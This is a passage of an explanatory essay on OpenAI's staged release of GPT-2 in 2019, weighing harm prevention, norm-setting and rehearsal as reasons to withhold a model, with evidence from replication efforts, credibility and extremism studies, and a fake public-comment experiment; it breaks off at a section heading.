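# How to judge early caution in releasing AI models: harm avoided, norms set or practice gained

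## What OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and the reasons it gave

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by predicting one word after another. It had trained the model in four sizes but published only the smallest that day, citing the risk that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released the others one at a time, ending with the largest in November. Shevlane, whose Oxford doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, knows of no earlier attempt to change how AI research is shared because of its risks.

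### Language models, weights and the habit of sharing

A language model attaches a probability to every word that might come next in a passage (strictly, the units are often fragments of words). Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from this product:

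p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the words in order, and the bar means "given". To write with the model, a user types an opening. The computer then draws the next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. The numbers that set the strength of its connections are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting values are the model's weights, which are stored in a file as a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further for their own purposes without asking its maker, and the maker cannot take the file back. Someone who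 has only the scientific paper must first pay to train the model.

AI researchers in 2019 expected one another to share this file. According to Shevlane, researchers who published a paper normally put the code online too, along with the trained model if training was expensive. Others could then check that the model performed as the paper claimed, and build on it. A shared expectation like this about what to publish, when and in what form is called a publication norm. Researchers did not always follow this one (Google and Facebook never shared some of the datasets they used), but it was strong enough for a departure to stand out. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) called the decision unusual because the field is "usually extremely open" about trained models.

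### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 used an existing method and was a larger version of a model that OpenAI had released in 2018. It had more than ten times the parameters and was trained on more than ten times as much data. The text came from about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well.

Because of its scale, GPT-2 could make a start on many tasks without the task-specific training that earlier systems generally needed. It also beat the previous record on seven of the eight standard tests of word prediction that Radford and colleagues tried. In one of these, LAMBADA, the system has to predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can do only by keeping a good deal of the earlier text in mind. The largest GPT-2 got 63% right, compared with 59% for the best earlier system and 46% for the smallest GPT-2, so the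 versions that OpenAI kept back were clearly better. Even the largest was still well short of specialized systems at summarizing and translating.

The other change was in the writing, and this was what worried OpenAI. The best-known sample in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), begins with two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued, "The scientist named the population, after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn." It gave the animals four horns in the next sentence, then added a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, an expedition and a valley with a natural fountain, all in passable news prose. Earlier models could not keep up a story for that long. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had picked the samples by hand, that GPT-2 produced a reasonable one about half the time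 on subjects common in the training data, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

### Four releases in nine months

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | The 124 million parameter model, code for generating text, the paper | The three larger models, the training code, the dataset |
| May | The 355 million parameter model, sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the dataset | The 774 million and 1.5 billion parameter models, the rest of the dataset |
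| August | The 774 million parameter model, a first report on the process, a template agreement for sharing models | The 1.5 billion parameter model |
| November | The 1.5 billion parameter model, an updated report | None of the four models |

Documents from early 2019 give other sizes for the same models. The February paper lists 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI explains in the notes to its public code repository, *gpt-2*, that its original counts were wrong, which is why people may have seen the small model called 117M and the medium one 345M.

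In February OpenAI announced no release schedule. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and wrote in an early version of the repository notes that it had released only the smallest model "for now". OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the original post. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models, intended to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each release before the next.

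The May update added a second mechanism, which OpenAI called partnership-based sharing, to give selected outside researchers early access to the larger models under contract. By August there were four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and detection, respectively. According to a summary of the terms in OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and had to give OpenAI any manuscript for safety review 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish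 only on safety grounds.

OpenAI may not have planned a staged release from the start, though later descriptions suggest it did. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as releasing a system gradually "over a predetermined amount of time", with GPT-2 as the example. But OpenAI had not fixed the time in advance. As late as August, it expected to publish the largest model "in a few months" and said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774 million parameter version, could change its mind. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had adopted a staged process instead of releasing the full model in February. The February text supports only a weaker claim, that OpenAI decided to withhold the model and promised to return to the subject. An assessment of the 14 February decision therefore has to treat it as a refusal to release the model, with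 no announced end date.

### The reasons in OpenAI's own texts

The February post gives malicious use as the immediate reason. OpenAI listed four things that people might do with such a model:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

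None of these was new in 2019. People already ran disinformation campaigns with fake accounts and hired writers. The worry was that a program that wrote convincing text on any subject would make such campaigns cheaper.

OpenAI wrote that other researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish its results. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The benefit it claimed was therefore modest, a delay of unknown length, and this matters for any later verdict on the decision. In the same post, OpenAI also urged governments to monitor how AI technologies spread and how fast their capabilities grow.

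OpenAI also gave a broader reason. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, OpenAI quoted the Charter and described the model as possibly an early case of those concerns. The Charter was at least ten months old by then, as Clark (2018), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives dated 18 April, had described it as recently published. In a slightly earlier 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, academics at Oxford and Cambridge, OpenAI staff and others had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication for security reasons, and had left the question open.

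Defenders of the decision most readily cite the passage in which OpenAI called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment, and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI was more confident that the field would eventually have to think about publication norms in some areas of research, as biotechnology and cybersecurity had long done, and it hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study. Staff members later told Shevlane that the step was partly symbolic. By writing this way, OpenAI was asking readers to value the attempt even if the decision turned out to be wrong and, less charitably, making itself hard to refute.

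OpenAI's emphasis changed over the months. When it explained its May release of the 355 million parameter model, it stressed its belief that many groups could train something similar, so withholding the model achieved little. It also cited demand for beneficial uses and evidence of how people were using the small model. In the final report, Solaiman and colleagues add that the delay allowed risk analysis between releases and, they hope, gave the public time to get used to mistrusting what it reads "a little more".

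### "Too dangerous to release"

Many people know the episode by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI did not write. The word "dangerous" appears nowhere in its February post or the May update. The earliest dated use seems to be a Guardian headline from the day of the announcement, which is preserved in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, a notice linking to the Guardian story. A day later, the Independent dropped the "may be" in its own headline, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Both newspaper headlines end with "say creators", attributing the claim to the people who built the software.

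Both headlines attribute the judgment to OpenAI. Someone there may have said as much to a reporter, since journalists saw the large model at work before outside researchers did, which annoyed some of the researchers. The written record is milder. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the headline overwrought and quotes OpenAI's own words, "concerns about malicious applications".

The difference between the two wordings affects how one judges the decision. If a laboratory declares a model too dangerous to release, a year without reported harm after the release is strong evidence against its claim. The same year is weaker evidence against a laboratory that reported a concern, admitted doubt and called its decision an experiment, because it predicted much less. Most people nevertheless argued about the press version. The Next Web recalled that the story "immediately became about the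 decision to withhold the full model", and that few outlets gave the research itself straightforward coverage. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote on Twitter as early as 15 February that part of the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches.

### The last release

In August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a language model as large as its biggest GPT-2, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the work. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released the 1.5 billion parameter version, and explained that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to study. It hoped this "test case" would be useful to future developers of powerful models. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

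By the final weeks of the delay, larger models were available for download, so withholding this one could protect the public only a little, if at all. OpenAI justified the remaining wait by what others might learn from watching the release process through to its end, a different reason from the one that dominated the headlines in February.

Observers at the time judged the decision by different standards. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Her remarks are compatible, since the first concerns the effect of withholding GPT-2 and the second concerns what other laboratories would do with their own models. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its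 own text generator, Grover, applauded the intent but doubted that the decision deserved so much fanfare.

People still argue about the release, although GPT-2 itself matters less now. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that training an equivalent model from scratch then cost about $20. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, was still publicly defending its caution in March 2025. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether to judge a decision like this one by the harm it prevented, the example it set for other developers, or how well it prepared OpenAI and others to handle a model that really was dangerous.

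## Three reasons to hold a model back and how to tell them apart

A developer might withhold a model to avoid harm, to set an example for other developers, or to prepare for later models. OpenAI has given each of these reasons for GPT-2 at one time or another. They are easy to confuse because they all support withholding the model, but they depend on different facts, so the same delay can achieve one aim and fail at another.

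### What each rationale requires

The harm-prevention rationale is that a model should be held back because releasing it now would cause harm. It assumes that somebody would misuse the model and could not get an equally good one elsewhere. The benefit of waiting therefore depends heavily on replication, which happens when another group builds a model about as capable as the one withheld. If replication takes a week, the delay protects people for a week. A longer delay may still only postpone the harm, unless the timing matters (before an election, for example) or others use the months to build defenses, such as software that detects machine-written text. The only sign of success would be an absence of harm during the delay and soon after it, so an assessor has to estimate what people would have done with the model. The rationale has failed if a comparable model was soon available anyway,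 or if hardly anyone wanted to misuse the one withheld.

The norm-setting rationale for holding a model back is that the example will change how others release theirs. For this to work, other developers have to hear of the decision, understand the reason for it and come to think they should do the same. Success would show only when they act that way with a model that calls for it, possibly years later. Whether or how people misused GPT-2 would reveal little about whether the norm took hold. If the attempt fails, developers could carry on as before, release more freely in protest, or learn to cite safety whenever they would rather not share something.

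Miles Brundage described this aim on the day of the announcement, in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview with three OpenAI staff. He said that laboratories had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI was now openly giving possible misuse as its reason, to try to establish the practice "as an explicit norm at AI Labs". His colleague Amanda Askell added that when a laboratory explains its thinking, even people who disagree can see how it reached the decision. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell caution from commercial secrecy and have nothing to imitate.

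The rehearsal rationale is that holding a model back teaches the organization how to handle a more dangerous one. It might learn who should make the decision and on what evidence, how to vet outside researchers, or what to tell journalists. This helps only if a more dangerous model arrives while the organization still has the people who learned these things, or at least their written procedures. The lessons also have to fit the new danger. Experience with a program that writes fake news may be of little use for one that breaks into computers. The rehearsal can be judged only when the more dangerous model arrives, by whether the organization has to improvise all over again.

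OpenAI stated this rationale most clearly in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it wrote, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", which meant treating current systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for. OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example. It now expects gradual progress, in which a developer learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching how people use it. Two laboratories that care equally about preparation could therefore make opposite decisions about the same model because they disagree about whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually.

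### Three thought experiments

One way to tell the reasons apart is to change one fact and ask whether the laboratory would still have a reason to withhold the model.

Suppose the laboratory knew for certain that the model was harmless. Waiting would then prevent no harm, but it could still be useful practice, like a fire drill. Staff could practice vetting partners and drafting announcements, but not the hardest part, which is deciding how dangerous a model is when nobody knows. Waiting might also help set a norm among other developers, but only while they didn't know the model was harmless. Once they knew, they would see a laboratory keeping a useful tool from people for no reason.

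Now suppose the laboratory shelves the model and publishes nothing, so nobody outside the laboratory ever hears of the decision. The decision then cannot set a norm. It can still prevent harm, and secrecy may even help, since people do not copy a model they have never heard of. The exception is harm that people can guard against once warned. Such a warning was part of OpenAI's case in February 2019, when it wrote that the public would need to become more skeptical of text found online. The laboratory can still practice its internal procedures, but not dealing with partners and the press.

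Suppose that AI progress stopped and no stronger model followed. Holding the current model back could still avoid harm, since a model that writes convincing spam does so whether or not a better one is coming. Rehearsal would be pointless. Setting a norm would also lose nearly all its value, because the norm could apply only to models no more dangerous than this one. If only the laboratory holding the model back stopped building new ones, setting a norm could still be useful because its example could influence competitors. Rehearsal would still be pointless, because the laboratory would have no later model to prepare for.

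| If … | Harm-prevention | Norm-setting | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the laboratory knew the model was harmless | No reason to withhold | A reason only while others believe there is a risk | A weaker reason, as a drill |
| nobody would hear of the decision | Still a reason, perhaps a stronger one | No reason | Still a reason, for internal procedures |
| no stronger model would follow | Still a reason | Almost no reason | No reason |

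OpenAI came close to running the first of these experiments in the last weeks of the delay, when larger models were already public. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI justified the remaining wait as a way to provide a complete example of a staged release, and no longer as a way to prevent harm. It may also have been reluctant to drop a plan so near the end.

OpenAI publicized the model by publishing samples and a paper and briefing reporters. Jack Clark told 80,000 Hours that this was like a lawn mower company opening its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil. He hypothesized that journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and that offering them this story might lead to a better discussion. A laboratory that cared only about keeping the model from misusers would have had little reason to publicize it, except to warn the public.

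### What OpenAI's staff said about their motives

The fullest evidence on motives comes from Shevlane's interviews. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, recalled that staff played with GPT-2 as it improved during 2018. Some of the people Cameron talked to said not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and posted unselected samples for colleagues, who grew more worried. Another staff member mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. These people feared what this particular model would do. That fear would have been a reason to withhold it even in secret, or even if no similar model were to follow, but not if they had known it to be harmless.

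Cameron also said that withholding GPT-2 was "a symbolic thing", and that much of the thinking came from asking, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" A colleague on the policy team agreed that there was "some symbolism". A symbol needs an audience, so this reason would not apply if the decision were kept secret. Cameron also made an argument about timing. He thought that AI would advance faster and faster, and that if people did not start changing publication norms while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would be very important. That argument would not apply if AI stopped advancing. It combines norm-setting with practice, since it concerns both what the field expects of researchers and whether anyone is prepared.

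The same event can weaken one reason for holding a model back and strengthen another. In January 2019, researchers at Google published a post about a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. If Google was about to build something similar and share it in the normal way, withholding GPT-2 would prevent less harm, but setting an example first would be more urgent. Cameron recalled that the post drove more of the thinking about the release because OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others started talking about it, which shows that OpenAI cared about influence as well as harm.

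OpenAI staff gave norm-setting as an aim from the start. Brundage spoke of a norm on the first day, and OpenAI wrote in the February announcement that it hoped to provide a case study. These early statements matter because Cameron was speaking in 2020, after OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse, when it would have been convenient to stress aims other than preventing harm.

There is less evidence from 2019 that OpenAI held GPT-2 back to gain practice. The best is in the May update, where OpenAI called staged release and partnerships mechanisms for publishing GPT-2 "and hopefully future releases". OpenAI said in 2025 that it had been practicing for a sudden jump, but that explanation fits the 2019 record poorly. On the day GPT-2 was announced, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world", so at least one person involved did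 not hold the belief to which OpenAI later attributed its caution. He could still have valued practice, because studying each version before releasing the next makes sense if progress is gradual.

The most likely reading of this testimony is that staff were worried about GPT-2 and that some of them already wanted a chance to try a different way of publishing. One of them, who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms and that doing something about them was harder. None of the testimony suggests that OpenAI would have withheld a model it thought harmless.

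### The student who was going to release a copy

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, heard the arguments from harm and from norms from different people within a week, and only one of the arguments changed his mind.

Leahy announced in a blog post that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would release his copy on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it during a university vacation, although he had never used this kind of model or the Google chips he trained it on. Google gave him free computing time, which he valued at about $43,000. The code that OpenAI had published was, he told Shevlane, "basically 80% of what you need". He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also said that the mystery around GPT-2 attracted him, because hackers find something more enticing when it is off limits. In his 11,000-word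 post he argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the post, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark argued that releasing the model could cause harm. He described misuse in more detail than OpenAI's announcement had, with examples such as Russia's social media campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the staff friendly and came away more worried about the risks, but he still planned to release the model.

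Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably not do much direct harm. He said a program that makes it easier to produce babble mattered little compared with the far more powerful systems to come. He saw the staged release as an early attempt to make caution normal before those systems existed, so that no laboratory would feel it had to rush one out. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

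Six days after his first post, Leahy announced that he would not release the copy. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasons at length. "[T]his isn't just about GPT2," he wrote. He argued that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule, and that others should respect their concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong". He still stood by most of his original arguments.

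By then, Leahy's copy had turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He thought he knew how to fix his copy. One forum commenter called his decision "purely symbolic", and another said Leahy agreed. This makes the case more useful for the thought experiments, because Leahy held back a model that added almost nothing to what misusers already had, and he did it for the sake of a norm.

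This is still one case, with several possible explanations. Leahy greatly admired the institute where Shlegeris worked, and the call with Clark had already weakened his confidence. His copy had also failed, so he had less to lose by giving way. Some commenters attributed his change of mind to status, since important people had taken a student seriously. Another replied that an hour of respectful attention from OpenAI had not been enough to change his mind. The episode does show that someone can accept the norm-setting rationale while doubting that the model in question would do much harm.

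The commenters also argued about whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing his plan. One pointed out that following a norm publicly helps to establish it. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if the post had not been public, so in a private exchange Leahy would probably have had only the argument that had failed to convince him.

### Whether norms and practice depend on a risk of harm

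Critics can accept that the three reasons are distinct and still argue that neither setting norms nor gaining practice justifies withholding a model unless it might cause harm. OpenAI presumably wanted to set the norm that developers should hold back models that might be dangerous. Withholding a model that everybody knows is harmless doesn't follow that norm, and it would teach other developers to withhold models indiscriminately or to ignore warnings. It would also be less useful as practice, because judging an uncertain danger is the skill that most needs practice.

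The objection is right about a model known to be harmless. But other developers can learn from a precaution that prevented no harm, provided the worry behind it was honest and had some basis at the time. Leahy's case meets this condition. His own copy posed no risk, but he was deferring to a concern that OpenAI really had about the original. If he had found out that OpenAI privately thought GPT-2 was harmless, he would have had no concern to respect.

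Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI on similar terms in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He expected someone to put an equivalent model online within a few months, so he did not think withholding the model would keep it from people for long. He called the case "a good toy example, with real implications", on which the field could work out what it expected of researchers before harder cases came. To serve as practice, a case needs stakes low enough that mistakes don't do too much harm, but real enough that people take it seriously.

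The three reasons can add up, but they are not independent. To take invented figures, suppose a laboratory estimates the loss from a delay at 10, mostly from lost uses of the model. It expects the delay to prevent harm worth 4, improve other laboratories' conduct by 5 and provide practice worth 3. Preventing harm would not justify the delay by itself, but the total benefit of 12 would. If everyone then learns that the model is harmless, the 4 disappears, along with most of the 5 and part of the 3, and the total falls far below 10. Setting norms and gaining practice can therefore help justify a delay when the risk is modest, but they cannot justify one when there is no credible risk.

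### Whether they can excuse any decision

A harder problem is that setting norms and gaining practice seem able to justify a delay whatever happens. If no harm appears, the laboratory can say it was setting an example. If nobody follows the example, it can say it was learning, and if it learned nothing, it can say the effort was ahead of its time. Zelikman ended his article by thanking OpenAI for starting a conversation, but that is a weak test of success, because a bad decision also starts one if it is controversial enough.

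A laboratory can answer this by setting its criteria in advance. If the aim is to set a norm, it could predict how many other developers will publish a misuse assessment before releasing their next large models, choose a date to check, and agree to count copies released in protest as a loss. If the aim is rehearsal, it could commit to writing down its procedure by the end of the delay and reporting at the next release whether staff used it and what it missed. It could also name an event that would end the delay, such as an equally capable model appearing elsewhere.

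OpenAI did some of this. It discussed the strategy again, as it had promised in February, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported work with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups, on questions researchers could ask themselves before publishing. In its May update, OpenAI had also listed what it weighed in releasing the 355 million parameter model. Besides replication, actual use and the demand for beneficial uses, the list included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work that took, demonstrations of what was possible and expert advice.

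These factors concern the harms and benefits of GPT-2, not whether other laboratories were changing their habits or whether OpenAI was getting better at release decisions. OpenAI also set no thresholds for them. A reader in 2019 could check whether OpenAI was considering replication, but could not tell what result would have led it to conclude that the example it had set had failed.

Criteria set in advance would have prevented anyone from inventing a purpose for the delay afterward. They would not have settled every argument, since a laboratory that later restricts its models may be protecting its profits rather than following the example of GPT-2. Someone judging the delay now can do something similar by giving credit only for aims that OpenAI declared before the results were in. Norm-setting easily meets that test, while the evidence that rehearsal meets it is thin.

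The norm-setting claim is also open to refutation, and one of its early proponents has argued against it. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that releasing GPT-2 slowly probably encouraged others to build and publish similar models, because they saw OpenAI depart from a norm and wanted to correct for it. He suspects there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released the model, though nobody can observe what would have happened. Leahy's story partly supports this view, since OpenAI's secrecy helped draw him into making a copy, but the appeal to a norm also stopped him from publishing it.

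## Judging the delay by the harm it avoided

Clark suspected that the slow release encouraged copies, which could have shortened the time misusers actually had to wait. Anyone judging the delay by the harm it avoided has to estimate that wait first.

### The calculation

The net benefit of a delay is roughly:

net benefit = (D × m) − R − B

D is the number of months by which withholding actually delayed access to a comparable model, so it stops growing when a good copy becomes available. m is the extra harm per month that people would have done by misusing the model, beyond what they could do anyway with weaker models, older software or hired writers. R is the value of the defensive research that couldn't be done without the model, and B is the value of the ordinary uses that people missed.

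Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory withholds a model for nine months, but a copy appears after five. Misusers would have done $200,000 of extra harm a month, so the delay avoids $1 million of harm before the copy appears. Over those five months, it also costs $300,000 in lost defensive research and $500,000 in lost ordinary uses, at $100,000 a month. The net benefit is $200,000. An assessor who wrongly counted all nine months would get $600,000. If misusers could have done half of the extra harm with weaker software, the delay would avoid only $100,000 of harm a month and result in a net loss of $300,000.

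The formula overstates the harm avoided by the delay, because it assumes that misusers never make up for lost time. It also treats m as constant, although each stage of OpenAI's release narrowed the gap between the models people had and the one still withheld. For GPT-2, there is a reasonable estimate of D, indirect evidence about m, and little evidence about R and B.

### How long the delay lasted

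OpenAI withheld the largest model for almost nine months, but Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a similar one after about four to seven months. The range seems to reflect three events. In late May, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) presented Grover, a family of models with the same design as GPT-2. The team gave the largest Grover model to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he looked applicants up on Google, so an impostor might well have obtained it. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who wanted to show that replication was easy, released OpenGPT-2, the first freely downloadable model of about the same quality as the largest GPT-2. Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, which was slightly larger and easier to steer.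 If the delay is counted only up to the Brown release, it lasted just over six months.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000, and the replicators' own figures are of the same order, except for one that includes a lot of waste.

| Project | Estimated cost | Result |
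|---|---|---|
| Grover | $25,000 for computing, $10,000 for collecting data | As large as the largest GPT-2, and better at fake news |
| Leahy's copy | $43,000 of free computing | Weaker than the smallest GPT-2 |
| OpenGPT-2 | $500,000 of free computing | Slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 |

Gokaslan and Cohen trained ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone could do it for under $10,000 if they were willing to wait more than a month for training. Leahy's problem was inexperience. He admitted in his *Addendum* that he had let his training and test data mix, which makes a model look better than it is. Zellers thought Leahy had nearly everything right and could have done much better with more data and another month.

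The price may not have been much of a barrier, because Google was giving computing away. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted papers that showed off its chips. After Leahy attracted attention, Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Leahy had first gotten access without telling Google anything about his project, and someone planning to misuse a model could perhaps have done the same.

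D also varies by misuser. A professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. For a state agency, the delay may have been about that long. For a spammer who could use a finished model but not train one, it lasted until somebody else put a copy online.

The later figure of $20 for retraining GPT-2 was for the smallest model, trained with the hardware and software of 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*), so it doesn't help us judge how much harm the delay avoided.

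Six months is still a long delay compared with some later ones. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

### How convincing readers found the text

The best evidence on m comes from studies that OpenAI's partners ran during the delay. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. In their early experiments, a person picked the most readable results, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these stories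 credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

Their follow-up study removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three model sizes, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each size, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The 355 million parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774 million model 6.72 and the 1.5 billion model 6.91.

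The last increase, from the 774 million version to the largest model, was 0.19 points, small enough to be due to chance. The largest model did produce more fully convincing stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774 million version. OpenAI cited the small average gain as a reason to release the largest model. That small gain also suggests that withholding the model after August, when the 774 million version was already public, avoided little harm, at least from fake news.

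The case for the delay seems somewhat stronger in the earlier months, since the step up from the 355 million model was more than three times as large. But readers were forgiving at every size. One reader noticed that a story by the 355 million model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while others called stories by the same model well researched. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. The study used a single topic and measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their minds.

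### Extremist text and the limits of detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute thought that extremists might care less about fake news than about flooding online discussions with their views. To see whether GPT-2 could help with this, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They used four collections: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works.

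They then prompted each of the four models with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt. The models soon picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that sorted the results by topic could largely separate the ideologies. Some passages were muddled. At one point the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos quoted such arguments to refute them.

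A group could therefore have made a propaganda generator from GPT-2. The researchers did not measure whether its output would recruit anyone, so we can't estimate from the study how much harm it would have done each month.

The harm would also depend on whether websites could spot the text. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and said in August that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be human-written.

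Fine-tuning made detection harder. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simpler detector's accuracy dropped to 76% after the model was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team found that Grover's detector missed most text from the team's extremist models but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, a moderator has reason to suspect a machine. Large platforms also had clues that didn't depend on how well the text was written, such as how fast an account posted and how many accounts shared an internet address.

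### Fake comments on a Medicaid proposal

One person did use GPT-2 to deceive an institution in 2019, as an experiment. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, had worked on collecting public comments on government proposals and realized how easily a program could swamp the process. He told the Harvard Gazette that he wanted federal agencies to understand the risk (*why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020).

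*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss used GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned the model on comments about similar proposals in other states, generated 179,034 comments, read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that made the most sense. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, his program submitted these to the federal website, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. The site blocked his computer after 897, so the program sent the rest through other addresses. He then tested 108 people who had shown they could spot obvious machine text. They correctly identified his comments 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. He told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

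Weiss used the 124 million parameter model, which OpenAI had released in February. He did not need the two larger versions that were also public by then. The delay could not have prevented his experiment, and someone could have run a malicious version from the day the small model came out. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to estimate m. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and more than 21 million of them came from programs that swapped synonyms in a template. People were already faking public opinion on this scale before GPT-2 existed. GPT-2 could make the fakes harder to find afterward, and only that improvement belongs in the calculation. Weiss recommended an inexpensive test at the point of submission that people pass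 easily and programs do not.

Computer-generated comments had not become a crisis for US regulators more than two years later, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article.

### Misuse found in 2019 and since

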